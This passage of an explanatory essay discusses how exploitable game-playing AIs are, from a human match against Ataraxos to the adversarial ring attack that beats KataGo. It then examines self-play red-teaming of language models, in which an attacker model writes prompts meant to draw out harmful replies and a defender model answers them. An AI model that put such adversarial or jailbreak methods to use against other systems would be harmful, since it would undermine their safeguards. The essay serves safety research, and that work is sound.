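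In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and held the number one ranking for more than 600 weeks. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Leaving out the draws, an evenly matched player would win at least 15 of 16 games about once in 3,800 attempts. Sokota and colleagues report the same probability but warn that the games weren't independent, because Niemeijer changed his approach during the match. At the world championship the following month, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

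The match was a better test of exploitability than most. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned an extra $100 for each win. He was in roughly the position of a best responder, who studies a fixed strategy and tries to beat it. He is one of the best players in history, and he didn't find a winning approach in 20 games.

Ataraxos's results against Niemeijer don't put an upper bound on Ataraxos's exploitability. No number of wins against humans would, since the opponent that does best against Ataraxos may play unlike any human. The results do give an estimated lower bound on Niemeijer's exploitability, if we treat his play as a fixed strategy. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, he averaged −0.7, so that bound is 0.7.

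A Go program can beat top professionals and still be highly exploitable. ELF OpenGo, an earlier program, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, yet the ring attack used against KataGo also works against it. Twenty games give humans much less practice at finding a weakness than the adversary that beat KataGo got from 545 million training steps.

Other recent results rest on the same kind of evidence. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for a real-time strategy game with hidden information, trained with ordinary policy-gradient self-play for seven days on four GPUs. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months on a public ladder. The ladder record is more informative because many people can look for weaknesses,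 but most of them are trying to win the next game rather than study one opponent.

### Attackers and defenders in language models

Some researchers have applied the same theory to language model safety. An attacker writes prompts meant to draw out a harmful reply, a defender answers them, and a judge, usually another model, decides whether each answer is safe. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Mickel Liu and colleagues (2025) use self-play to train a single model in both roles, a method called Self-RedTeam. They state that if self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, the defender is guaranteed to answer every prompt safely.

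The reasoning is a special case of the result for single strategies. Suppose the defender scores 1 for a safe answer and −1 for an unsafe one, the attacker scores the opposite, and every prompt has at least one safe answer, possibly a refusal. A defender who always answers safely always scores 1, so the game's value to the defender is 1. An equilibrium defender therefore also scores 1 against every attacker, including one that always sends the same prompt, so it must answer every prompt safely.

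The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The attacker must be free to deviate to any prompt, including those its network would never write.
- Some safe answer must exist for every prompt.
- The judge must be right, because the proof covers only answers that the judge calls safe.
- Training must actually reach an equilibrium.

A near-equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee. If the defender's shortfall is $\epsilon$, the chance of an unsafe answer to any prompt is at most $\epsilon/2$. If a single prompt gets an unsafe answer 40% of the time, the shortfall is at least 0.8, however well the defender handles other prompts.

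The last condition is the hardest to check. Every prompt fails against a perfect defender, but a weak attacker's prompts also all fail against a defender that has learned to handle only those prompts. In both cases the attacker has nothing to learn from because its score is constant, and a trainer who sees the attacks stop working can't tell which kind of defender they have.

Liu and colleagues' defender did better on safety benchmarks than defenders trained against a fixed attacker, and self-play produced more varied attacks than training against a fixed defender. These improvements are useful, but a benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts, so it gives a lower bound on the defender's exploitability only if the defender answers at least one prompt unsafely.

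The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go used a similar training loop, and by the end KataGo usually beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. A new adversary then won 81% of its games against this KataGo at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should be easier to defend than a language model. Go limits the legal moves each turn and its rules settle who won, but an attacker can send a language model almost any text and the judge can make mistakes.
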